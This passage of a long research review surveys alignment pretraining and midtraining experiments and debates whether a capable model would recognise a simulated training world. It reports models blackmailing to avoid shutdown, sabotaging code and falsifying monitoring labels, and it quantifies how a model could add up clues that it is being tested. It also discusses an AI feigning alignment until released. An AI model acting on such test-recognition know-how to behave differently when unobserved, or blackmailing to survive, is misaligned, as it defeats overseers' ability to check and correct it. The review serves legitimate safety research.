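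Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that capabilities generalise further than alignment. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which training corrects, but a bad goal can go uncorrected because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. Nate Soares makes a similar case in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far beyond its training, and that its alignment will fail at that point. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

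*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay from the company Goodfire AI, gives the example of an AI that has learned from a quirk in its training data that logarithms usually start with a 2. When its model of a suspension bridge goes wrong, it can find the error and drop the habit. Now suppose it has also learned to enjoy making people dependent on it. That desire won't make any calculation fail, and whether the AI tries to drop it depends on what else it wants. The essay compares this to people, who try to calm their nerves before a maths test but feel no need to give up condoms just because evolution favours reproduction.

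This seems to me the stronger argument about an AI that acts alone for a long time.

It has less force while developers are still monitoring the AI, because a developer who notices customers growing dependent on the refund assistant can retrain it. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, reconciles the two claims in part by tracing them to different assumptions about how autonomous or supervised the AI is. Its conclusion is still mostly pessimistic.

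### Pretraining on stories of well-behaved AI

Text about AI often describes machines that lie and seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model more likely to behave badly, and whether text about well-behaved AI makes it less likely to. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, and varied only the text about AI.

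Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions for the tests, based on writings on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an AI two actions, with the misaligned one made tempting. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

For 2,671 of the questions, other models wrote thousands of documents each about AIs in similar situations, including news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film plots. The AI chose the aligned action in about half of the documents and the misaligned one in the other half, and the documents explained why it had avoided the alternative. To see whether any effect spread, the team wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbook material.

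The figure of about 11 billion tokens cited for this experiment covers all 14.9 million documents, both aligned and misaligned, but no model trained on all of them. The model given aligned documents trained on 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. Together these made up about 1% of its training data, the top of the range Noosphere89 suggested for data about values.

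Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus aligned documents | 9% | 6% |

The first column nearly tests the models on their training material, since each question had about 2,800 documents illustrating one of its answers. The fall from 40% to 6% in the second column is better evidence, although those questions had the same format and author as the first set, and similar themes.

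Adding examples of AI behaving well worked better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model knew little about these situations, while the aligned documents often showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. This is a reason not to rely on ignorance to keep a model well behaved, which is what Millidge hoped to do with dangerous knowledge.

All the models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. The effect survived post-training, but this wasn't a hard test because the safety examples mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests rather than deception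 or the pursuit of power.

Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Training on descriptions of AI misconduct may have made that behavior easier to discourage in post-training.

The documents also worked when added late in training. A model trained on 500 million tokens of them only after midtraining chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. This gives little support to Noosphere89's emphasis on starting early, but it means the method can be tried on an existing model without retraining it from scratch. The aligned documents lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

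These models were too weak to work as agents, so the experiment measured only which of two written options they picked. The cost of pretraining also kept the team from repeating its runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One version was trained on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the documents' effect.

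On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. But the differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three models scored much higher. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions.

The difference then largely disappeared. On seven chat tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same, with two exceptions. The model trained on aligned documents did better in a blackmail scenario, and the other did better on a benchmark about concern for long-term human well-being. In the chat test closest to real use, each model wrote the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, chosen because they tended to draw out deception. The two models showed no clear difference there, or in tests where they acted as agents and had chances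 to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks. Averaged across the agent tests, all three models behaved about equally well.

This is consistent with the results of Tice and colleagues, since both teams found an effect on the questions they shared, and Tice and colleagues had no comparable chat or agent tests. But it shows that a good score on those questions is weak evidence about what a more capable model will do elsewhere.

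OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from 500 million, so this can't be the whole explanation unless a stronger model needs more. Later training also differed. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's models had extensive practice at solving problems and reasoned before they answered. The documents may also have taught the models only how an AI responds to an obvious moral dilemma. An agent working on failing code may not connect its situation with those stories.

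On the chat tests, models trained on either kind of document were at least as well aligned as models trained without them. The researchers suspect that any discussion of AI misconduct makes it more noticeable to the model, which would also fit the odd result in the earlier experiment. They also suggest that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests, but they didn't measure this.

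### Teaching the reasons as well as the behaviour

Anthropic has reported more success with documents. In 2025, it found that models from several companies sometimes took drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behaviour in Claude, Anthropic's family of models, largely to gaps in safety training. That training was mostly ordinary chat, and when Claude had to act with tools, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. It also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

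The team generated documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have) and stories about AIs that live up to it. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't written around blackmail or similar tests, so the improvement generalized somewhat beyond what they covered.

Kutasov and colleagues say that the gains also lasted through reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning targeted harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's targeted problem-solving. Unlike OpenAI's documents, Anthropic's described one named character in detail, and later training taught the model to play that character. The Anthropic team also used test results to compare many versions of its training data, so some of the improvement may come from choosing data that suited the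 tests.

Its experiments with example conversations show more clearly what kind of data works. The figures are averages over three tests that tempt the model with blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime:

| Training conversations | Size | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| The AI doesn't take the bait | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The AI doesn't take the bait and usually discusses its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
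| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The result from the advice conversations is the most encouraging because they looked so little like the tests. The user faces the dilemma, and the AI only gives advice. The quality of the training data also mattered more than the quantity. The model trained on these conversations did better on a broader automated assessment than models trained on far more honeypot data, and when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%.

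Training directly on honeypots was less reliable. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, the model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. One LessWrong commenter feared a similar result if companies patched the particular misbehaviour they had caught.

In work from the summer of 2026, Anthropic explored a wide range of simulated workplaces to look for new failures. It found cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers. These cases show that a low blackmail rate is weak evidence that a model will avoid other kinds of misconduct. They don't show that teaching with documents failed, because the developers train their models differently.

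### How easily later training overrides the documents

The most demanding tests so far come from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026). They use an invented world in which an AI dispatcher chooses one of five ships for a trading voyage. Some models were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The largest model had about 110 billion parameters and was trained on 190 million tokens of these documents.

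The researchers then trained each model on the same 8,192 example decisions, in which following the charter and seeking profit meant choosing the same ship. The examples taught the task without showing which motive was right, so the documents determined which one each model learned. When the two motives later required different choices, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit-trained model chose profit 92% of the time.

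Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive undid most of this. The charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose profit 46% of the time.

A simple calculation shows why so few examples can matter. Suppose the documents leave odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the charter. Examples that fit both motives equally well don't change those odds, however many the developer adds. But if each conflicting example is only 5% more likely under the profit motive, 164 of them multiply the odds in favour of profit by 1.05¹⁶⁴, or about 3,000. Neural networks don't update their goals this neatly, but ambiguous examples clearly can't cancel out the conflicting ones.

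Real post-training data almost certainly contains conflicts like this. A developer might generate thousands of documents about a refund assistant that never promises what it can't deliver. In most training conversations, the honest reply may also score best. But if the reward model scores a warm false promise higher in a small share of them, only those conversations distinguish honesty from pleasing the customer, and they train the assistant to please the customer.

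The developer might not notice this by talking to the assistant. In ordinary chat, the charter-trained model with conflicting examples explained and endorsed the charter about as often as the one without them. The models differed only when they had to choose a ship, and the difference grew as following the charter became more expensive.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules it had read about but never practised. The charter has seven rules, and the example decisions covered five. On the other two, reading about the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The improvement shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them. This is a serious limitation because developers want documents to cover situations they can't demonstrate.

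Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In another model, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 points when training continued with example decisions, but by only 8 points when it continued with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the more profitable ship. The models in OpenAI's experiment may similarly have kept what they learned about good conduct without acting on it.

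The invented world is simple, and choosing profit in it is hardly a moral failure. AI companies may also have better methods than the published ones. Even so, the pattern fits Anthropic's results, in which documents helped when combined with later training that taught the same values.

Teaching values during reinforcement learning may be more dependable. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), had a language model invent difficult conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, along with criteria for grading the answers. These conversations made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning. The trained model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other alignment tests, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. Thirty improvements and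 three declines were statistically significant.

In another run, the added conversations were all about health, but the model also cheated less on coding tasks and deceived less. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that training on the full range of topics made a model more resistant to later training on harmful medical answers. This is good evidence that synthetic data can teach values that carry over to other kinds of task, at least when the model practises them and a grader rewards the results. Training this way also makes the developer more dependent on the grader being right.

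### Would a model treat the documents as fabricated?

A forum post from June 2026, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that these methods might work on moderately capable models and then fail badly on stronger ones. Language models are good at inferring where a text came from. Synthetic documents about AI are written by models, and nothing else in the training data refers to them, so a capable model might recognise them as fabricated. It could then conclude that its developers had tried to manipulate its view of the world because they didn't trust it.

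The post raises the concern that a model that made that discovery might identify with a familiar character from fiction, the sheltered child who learns that their parents lied, comes to resent them and breaks free. Such a model might be prone to deceiving its developers. The post recommends honest training data instead, and gives Claude's constitution as an example because it sets out principles without trying to change what Claude believes about the world.

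Part of the argument rests on research into how models treat unreliable sources. According to the post, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found evidence that models can learn a document's quality without being told, and absorb its contents accordingly. A commenter replied that Slocum and colleagues (2025) had found that the stated source's reliability made little or no difference when developers implant beliefs through synthetic documents.

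The second finding is more reassuring for small additions to what a model knows than for large changes. Slocum and colleagues also found that implanted beliefs were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world, and that the model represented them differently from what it really knew. The post's author suspects that as models gain a more connected picture of the world, they may treat alignment documents the same way. Both studies also used far less data than alignment pretraining. Slocum and colleagues trained on about 20 million tokens, and the post's author estimates about 2 million for the earlier study, while a single model in the experiment by Tice and colleagues saw 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents.

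The commenter saw no evidence for the backfire argument and thought a model with no early lessons in good conduct was more likely to resent its later training. Another reply questioned the timing, since a model would have to either understand its own situation during pretraining, which seems unlikely, or later recall the documents in enough detail to reason about them. By then it would have seen synthetic text on many subjects and would have no particular reason to single out the documents about AI. The documents would also have served their purpose already if they had given the model a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

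The author agreed about the timing but still thought a model could draw on traces of the documents once post-training had given it a personality. The author argued that documents about AI behaviour, unlike synthetic maths problems, are meant to change what a model believes about the world, but accepted that the evidence was weak.

Both sides liked the idea of telling the model what the documents are for. The commenter doubted that labelling them as synthetic would make them less effective, and Anthropic's experience offers some support, since its stories were clearly fictional and still helped. A direct test would train two models on the same documents, labelled for only one of them, and compare their behaviour. If the labelled documents still worked, labelling would address much of the worry about deception. It wouldn't help with Millidge's almost-real world, because the honeypots there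 work only if the model treats them as real.

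## Does skill at real problems imply the ability to recognise a simulation?

The sharpest disagreement in the discussion below *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"* was over whether a capable model would mistake a simulated world for the real one. One commenter expected a model to recognise the simulation with the same skills that made the model worth building.

### The exchange of September 2024

The commenter first imagined a superhuman model trained on all the world's data. It could check whether recorded history made sense, and in particular whether people had adopted the kinds of proposal it would have made. To fool it, developers would have to forge a history of the world since 2020. Stopping its training data at 2020 wouldn't work, because the model would learn from new words and shifts in usage in the developers' prompts that time had passed. The commenter added that a model with bad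 goals could use this knowledge to keep its misconduct below the level its developers would notice.

Noosphere89 replied that the model would see very little real-world data, and so would have no reason to suspect that its world was artificial.

The commenter's answer is very short. A model that performs well on real problems after synthetic training should also perform well at assessing whether it is in a simulation, and narrowing its expertise sounds distinctly harder than using mostly synthetic data. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

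1. A model trained mostly on synthetic data is useful only if it does well on real problems, which differ from its training.
2. Doing well on them takes a general ability to work out an unfamiliar situation from evidence.
3. Simulated and real situations differ, so there is evidence about which is which.
4. The model knows enough to use this evidence, because removing the relevant knowledge would be hard and would cost it other skills.
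5. A useful model will therefore be good at judging whether it is in a simulation.

Noosphere89 marked the comment with a "disagree" symbol. When another reader asked why, Noosphere89 admitted to being less confident than before, but said that an AI's sources of information are much easier to control than a person's. In theory, developers could censor just enough data that the model wouldn't think a simulation likely, though Noosphere89 worried that this might be difficult in practice.

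Censoring would remove knowledge that the model needs for the judgement. But a model could also have the knowledge and never think to apply it. Noosphere89 expected this of a model raised on synthetic data, at least until a sim-to-real stage at the very end of training, and compared the model's position to ours, since people couldn't break out of a simulation if they lived in one. Another commenter objected that people have only recently thought of the possibility and have barely tried to test it. The objection to the comparison is fair, but it also supports Noosphere89's expectation. People farmed, built cities and did physics for a very long time without seriously asking whether their world was simulated, so skill at real problems doesn't automatically raise the question.

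### What one conversation can reveal

Suppose someone shows the refund assistant a single conversation, which is equally likely to come from the training world or the real shop. The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of conversation limits how accurately any detector can tell which world it came from. TV is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between the two worlds. If 80% of simulated customers and 50% of real ones give an order number in their first message, and the conversations are otherwise alike, the distance is 0.3.

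A detector can make two kinds of mistake, calling a real conversation simulated or a simulated one real. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, start from an established result, Le Cam's lemma, by which the rates of these two mistakes add up to at least 1 − TV. A detector that always picks the world in which the conversation is more probable reaches this limit. When both worlds are equally likely, the chance of a mistake is half the sum of the two rates, so the best possible detector is right with probability

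1/2 + TV/2.

In the example this is 65%. Greater intelligence can't improve on it, because the limit applies to every method of using that one conversation. (The equal chances matter. If 999 conversations in 1,000 were simulated, a detector could be right 99.9% of the time by always answering "simulated".)

The distance between the worlds also limits how badly transfer can go. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pay a refund. Leaving aside sampling error, they prove that

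real error ≤ simulated error + D + λ.

D measures how different the two worlds are for this particular kind of model. Any two decision rules the model could learn will disagree on some share of cases in each world, and D is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair of rules. It is never greater than the total variation distance. λ is the smallest sum of error rates in the simulation and in reality that a single rule can achieve. If λ is large, no rule suits both worlds, and the developer can't expect good results in the real shop from simulated training alone.

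Suppose the assistant decides wrongly in 5% of simulated cases and λ is 2%. Using the total variation distance as an upper limit on D gives these figures:

| Distance between the worlds (TV) | Best detector's accuracy on one conversation | Highest possible error in the real shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | No limit |

These results count against the simplest form of the commenter's inference. The theory guarantees transfer only when the simulated and real worlds are so similar that one conversation contains little evidence about which world it came from.

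However, the last column shows upper limits, not predictions. Skills often transfer between worlds that anyone could tell apart. For example, the block-locating network was trained with domain randomisation in deliberately unrealistic scenes, and it worked on webcam images. So a model may do well in the real world because its training world was nearly the same, or because it learned what two very different worlds have in common. The commenter's inference holds only if the worlds differ, and good performance on real problems doesn't show that they do.

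Millidge's false loopholes mostly affect λ. The same refund request needs different handling at the lax simulated bank than at the stricter real one, but nothing in the request shows which bank it involves. A model that tried the loophole in the simulation would get a result consistent with everything it had learned. Such loopholes are therefore hard to recognise from the inputs and reduce the model's real-world competence only in the situations where developers planted them.

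Developers who have some real conversations can estimate how far the simulation is from the real world by training a classifier to tell real conversations from simulated ones. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) gives the estimated divergence as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. An error rate of 50% gives zero, and 35% gives 0.6, which is twice the distance in the order-number example because this definition of divergence includes a factor of two. Reducing the divergence has a safety benefit as well as a commercial one, since a more realistic simulation is both better supported by the theory of transfer and harder to recognise.

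The estimate depends on the classifier, though. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes the bound as a trade-off involving the "incapacity" of the available rules to detect a difference between the worlds. A more capable model can learn subtler rules, so it may find clues that the developer's classifier missed. In this respect the commenter is right that recognition improves with ability, although the total variation distance still limits it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same three terms in later bounds and describes one of them, λ, as impossible to estimate.

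### How small clues add up

A model can usually use more than one observation. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes a proof that even the best detector does only slightly better than chance when human and AI-written text overlap strongly. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the proof concerns a single sample, and that someone trying to identify an automated social media account can read many of its posts. If the two distributions differ at all, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of independent samples. The number needed can grow with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions, so halving that distance may require four times as many samples.

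Bayes' rule shows how this works for an observer who starts out sceptical. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability in a simulation divided by its probability in reality. After each observation, the observer multiplies the odds of being in a simulation by this ratio. The natural logarithms of the ratios, measured in nats, add up over independent observations. Suppose the observer is in a simulation and each observation contributes 0.02 nats on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.02. With only one observation this weak, the best detector in the earlier test would be right at most 55% of the time.

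An observer who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 needs ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats, to reach even odds. This takes

6.9 / 0.02 ≈ 345 observations.

Another 345 of these faint clues would typically bring the odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Because each clue is so faint, chance could easily leave the odds 40 times higher or lower than even after the first 345. Some clues are much stronger. A courier's website that confirms every tracking number, including mistyped ones, might be a hundred times more likely in a simulation, which would make it worth 4.6 nats, as much as 230 of the faint clues.

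Starting with a much lower probability makes little difference. An observer who begins with odds of one to a billion reaches even odds after 1,036 observations, only three times as many. But if the observer assigns zero probability to being in a simulation, no amount of evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Noosphere89's first reply therefore works for a model that never considers the possibility, but gives little protection against one that considers it very unlikely.

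Clues probably add up more slowly than this. The calculation treats observations as independent, but one AI model may write all the simulated customers. After the assistant has met fifty oddly polite customers, the next one adds almost no new evidence. The calculation also assumes that the observer remembers everything. An assistant that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones can only add up the clues from that conversation, perhaps a dozen in a refund case but hundreds in a research task that lasts for days. Training could store the evidence in the model's weights, but only if noticing it helped the model to predict text or earn reward.

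The observer also has to know how probable each observation would be in the real world. A model that has seen only synthetic customers can't tell that real ones are less polite. Noosphere89's position is most convincing here, because the formulas assume a detector that knows both distributions, and a model trained only on synthetic data knows just one. That model could still notice contradictions within the simulation, such as a customer whose address changes between messages. It also gets real data to compare against in the sim-to-real stage, or earlier if even 0.1% of its training data is real, because in a large run that is still enough text to learn how people write.

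Cannell's and Millidge's worlds therefore protect against recognition in different ways. A model in a fantasy world is not taught that it might be in a simulation, though the world would look obviously different from ours to anyone who knew both. In an almost-real world, each observation contains much less evidence of the simulation, but the model already knows that simulations are possible and could recognise one as the evidence accumulates.

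### Does a model keep the clues?

A model can't use clues in its input to recognise a simulation if it has learned to discard them. Ganin and colleagues designed a method that trains a model to discard such clues, reasoning from the theory of Ben-David and colleagues that skills should transfer well when the model relies on features that are the same in simulation and in the real world.

Their network has three parts that train together. A feature extractor turns the input into a set of internal numbers, a label predictor uses these numbers to do the task, and a domain classifier uses them to predict whether the input came from the training world or from the world where people will use the model. Training adjusts the domain classifier's weights to make its predictions more accurate, and adjusts the feature extractor's weights to help the label predictor and make the domain classifier less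 accurate. This takes only one extra layer, which leaves the numbers unchanged on the way forward and reverses the sign of the domain classifier's corrections on the way back.

This domain-adversarial training improved transfer in image classification and in judging whether product reviews were favourable. For the refund assistant, it would mean keeping information that helps decide refunds and discarding information that only shows whether the customer is invented.

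The method shows that a model's skills can transfer without the model being good at recognising a simulation. The skills transfer partly because the model has lost the information it would need to recognise one. This counterexample is narrow, because these networks sorted inputs into a few categories and could ignore nearly everything else. A refund assistant has to pay attention to wording, dates and order numbers, which also contain clues that it is in a simulation. Training the domain classifier also requires real examples, which is awkward for a developer who wants to keep real data away from the model. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) warns that even when a model's features look alike in both domains, the correct answers for those features may differ.

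Training a language model to predict text has the opposite effect. Suppose half the conversations in the training data are simulated, and 90% of simulated customers end by saying thank you, compared with 50% of real ones. If a model can't tell the two apart, its best prediction is 70% every time, which gives an average loss of 0.61. A model that can infer the source from the earlier messages can predict 90% for simulated customers and 50% for real ones, which lowers the loss to 0.51. So training unintentionally rewards the model for inferring the source.

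A model can learn to tell sources of text apart without having the concept of a simulation. It may learn only that a customer who writes in one style is likely to say thank you, and not that such customers are invented. Developers usually mix text from several AI models with at least some human text, which is close to ideal for learning this. If all the training text came from a single synthetic source, there would be no contrast to learn. Reinforcement learning on simulated tasks adds to the pressure to distinguish sources only if the rewarded actions differ between them.

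### What would it cost to censor the knowledge?

The commenter thought narrowing might work for a model that knew only true mathematical theorems, learned from synthetic data. Even so, the commenter thought the model would probably identify itself at some point after it began to investigate decision theory, statistical inference and machine learning. A theorem about learning from samples describes a learner, and a model that was good at mathematics might notice that it fits the description. But it would still know very little about its situation, because the theorem contains nothing about companies or tests.

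A mathematics-only model could be valuable, since mathematics is one of the subjects in which synthetic training works best, but it couldn't handle refunds. For most other work, the knowledge that developers would want to remove overlaps with what the job requires. A refund assistant has to recognise forged receipts and customers using false identities, which is much of the skill it would need to recognise a simulated customer. A coding assistant works with test environments and made-up data every day, so it needs to know about them too.

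Researchers who build language models of the past have to censor their data unusually thoroughly, because they want the model to contain no information from after a certain date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. The team wrote rules to remove web addresses, as well as the library stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' names that later librarians had added to the scanned books. It also built a new tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) to keep modern words out of the model's vocabulary.

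Post-training could have undone this work, because developers usually take example answers from present-day people or AI models. Luo and colleagues instead built every answer from a pre-1913 document, allowing only words from that document and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They collected nearly 288,000 examples this way.

The cutoff seems to have mostly worked. Models of this kind assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoff dates than to descriptions of earlier events, whereas a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed little change with the date of the event. But Luo and colleagues say it is still difficult to remove every leak. An earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google". Another, with 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cutoff, correctly named the American president in 1936, though this could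 have been a lucky guess, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930. The commenter raised the same difficulty about stopping the data at 2020, because whatever people later add to old text can carry traces of the present.

The 1913 model is also much less capable than modern ones. It scored 43% on a test of easy school science questions, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters, scored 77%. Even GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about a fifth the size of the 1913 model, scored 51%. Censorship accounts for only part of this gap. The team also had little text to work with, much of it badly scanned, and the questions were in modern English.

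Removing one subject from the training data harms a model much less than removing everything after a date. *Alignment Pretraining* showed that researchers can filter out most discussion of AI and still train a working model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered pretraining data to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Filtering in several stages usually did less damage to the model's general knowledge than filtering in a single stage, but left slightly more of the unwanted knowledge.

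In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and actively suppressed medical knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, then alternated normal training with steps that pushed the weights in the opposite direction to make the model worse at medicine. Restoring the knowledge to a model with 1 billion parameters then took over 20 times as many tokens from medical papers as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

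These results support Noosphere89's claim that developers can keep a chosen subject out of a model. But the idea that one's surroundings might be fake would be harder to filter out than medicine, which has its own vocabulary and journals. The idea turns up in children's stories, philosophy and accounts of confidence tricks, and a capable model could put it together from ordinary concepts such as testing and pretending. Glarou and Jaggi also wanted to stop outsiders from teaching the model what its developers had left out. A developer who raised a model in a simulated world would have to teach it some of the omitted material in the sim-to-real stage.

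The commenter's claim about difficulty therefore looks right. Developers routinely produce trillions of synthetic tokens, but a team trying to hide the last century from a model couldn't be sure it had removed every trace.

### Answering, wondering and acting

The commenter claimed that a skilled model would be good at assessing whether it was in a simulation. The evidence best supports this claim if it means that the model would answer correctly when asked, because the question itself raises the possibility. A model with broad skills and some knowledge of the real world should do well if the simulation differs noticeably from reality, or if the model sees enough of it for small differences to add up. No model could recognise a perfect copy from the inside, and a narrow model may have learned to ignore the clues, but these exceptions are unlikely to apply to an AI that can do research or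 run a business. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), frontier models can already tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use substantially better than chance.

To raise the possibility unprompted that it is in a simulation, a model needs the concept of a simulation and an occasion to use it, as well as skill. Research and debugging provide many occasions, because both involve asking why a result looks wrong, and the right explanation is often a faulty or artificial test set-up. The commenter's inference is therefore still fairly good for a model that does this kind of work. It is weaker for a refund assistant, which may handle thousands of cases without needing to explain an odd order number. Noosphere89's argument that a model has no reason to consider the possibility applies best to such assistants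 and to models early in training.

A skilled model that recognises a simulation won't necessarily behave differently in it. It also needs a reason to, such as a goal that its developers would correct if they saw it, or a habit from training in which one kind of behaviour was rewarded in obvious tests and another elsewhere. An honest assistant could be certain that a customer was invented and still refuse to promise falsely that the customer's money would arrive by tomorrow. A model with good values and one with bad values could be equally good at spotting a honeypot, so developers can't tell from this ability alone whether a model's values are good.

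## Would it help if a deployed model suspected it was still in a simulation?

Millidge and Noosphere89 want a model in a simulated world to believe that the world is real. Other researchers have suggested the reverse, leaving a deployed model unsure whether it is still in a simulation. A misaligned model that thought its developers might still be testing it would have a reason to behave well even when nobody was watching.

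### Nested simulations

In one version, developers train an AI in a small simulated world, release it into a larger one, and repeat this a few times. When the deployed AI sees a chance to take control, it may hold back because it suspects that the people around it aren't its real creators. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this plan in *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they keep hearing it from AI researchers, and are uncomfortable with how senior some of them are at AI companies.

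*The Reverse Basilisk*, a forum post, describes an AI that has discovered it is in a test and pretends to be aligned until people let it out. Because the AI has only ever lived in a simulation, it can't be sure that the world outside is real. It has better grounds for doubt than any person, because it already knows that somebody has built one simulation.

A history of false releases is fairly weak evidence, though. Suppose eight apparent releases have all turned out to be further simulations. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for predicting from a track record alone, puts the chance that the next one is also false at (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. A single observation that is a hundred times more likely in reality than in a simulation would shift the odds to about 11 to 1 in favour of reality. The plan therefore depends mostly on how different the real world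 looks from the earlier simulations.

### Bostrom's version

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it anthropic capture in *Superintelligence* (2014, pp. 134–135). In his version, the developers don't have to build any simulations.

Bostrom reasons that an advanced civilisation could simulate an early superintelligence using a small fraction of its resources, because such an AI uses only a small part of one planet's resources. If even a modest share of advanced civilisations did this, there could be a great many simulated early AIs. An AI that can't tell whether it is one of them should give the possibility substantial weight.

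How a model acts on this suspicion depends on its goals. Bostrom's example of an insatiable goal is making as many paperclips as possible, where twice as many is twice as good. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation where good behaviour earns it a million paperclips, but thinks that taking over the real world would bring 10²⁰. The expected value of attempting a takeover is still far higher, at about 10¹⁷ paperclips. Such an AI would act as though the world were real even if it thought this very unlikely.

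An AI with a modest goal, such as 45 virtual paperclips, can get everything it wants inside a simulation. Bostrom also describes an AI that wants secret number sequences, which its developers hand out one at a time. It gets 99% of its possible satisfaction from the first sequence, 99% of the remainder from the second, and so on. If rebelling always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next sequence and cooperating always carries a risk below 1%, the AI always cooperates. On those figures, a 2% suspicion that it is in a simulation would be enough to make it cooperate, provided that any simulators would withhold the next sequence if it rebelled.

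That proviso matters because the AI also has to believe that most simulators would reward cooperation. If it does, Bostrom thinks a line in the sand, backed by a simulator that doesn't exist, could restrain it better than a steel door. But the method works worst on the most ambitious AIs, and developers who could reliably give an AI modest goals would have less need for the method.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to know

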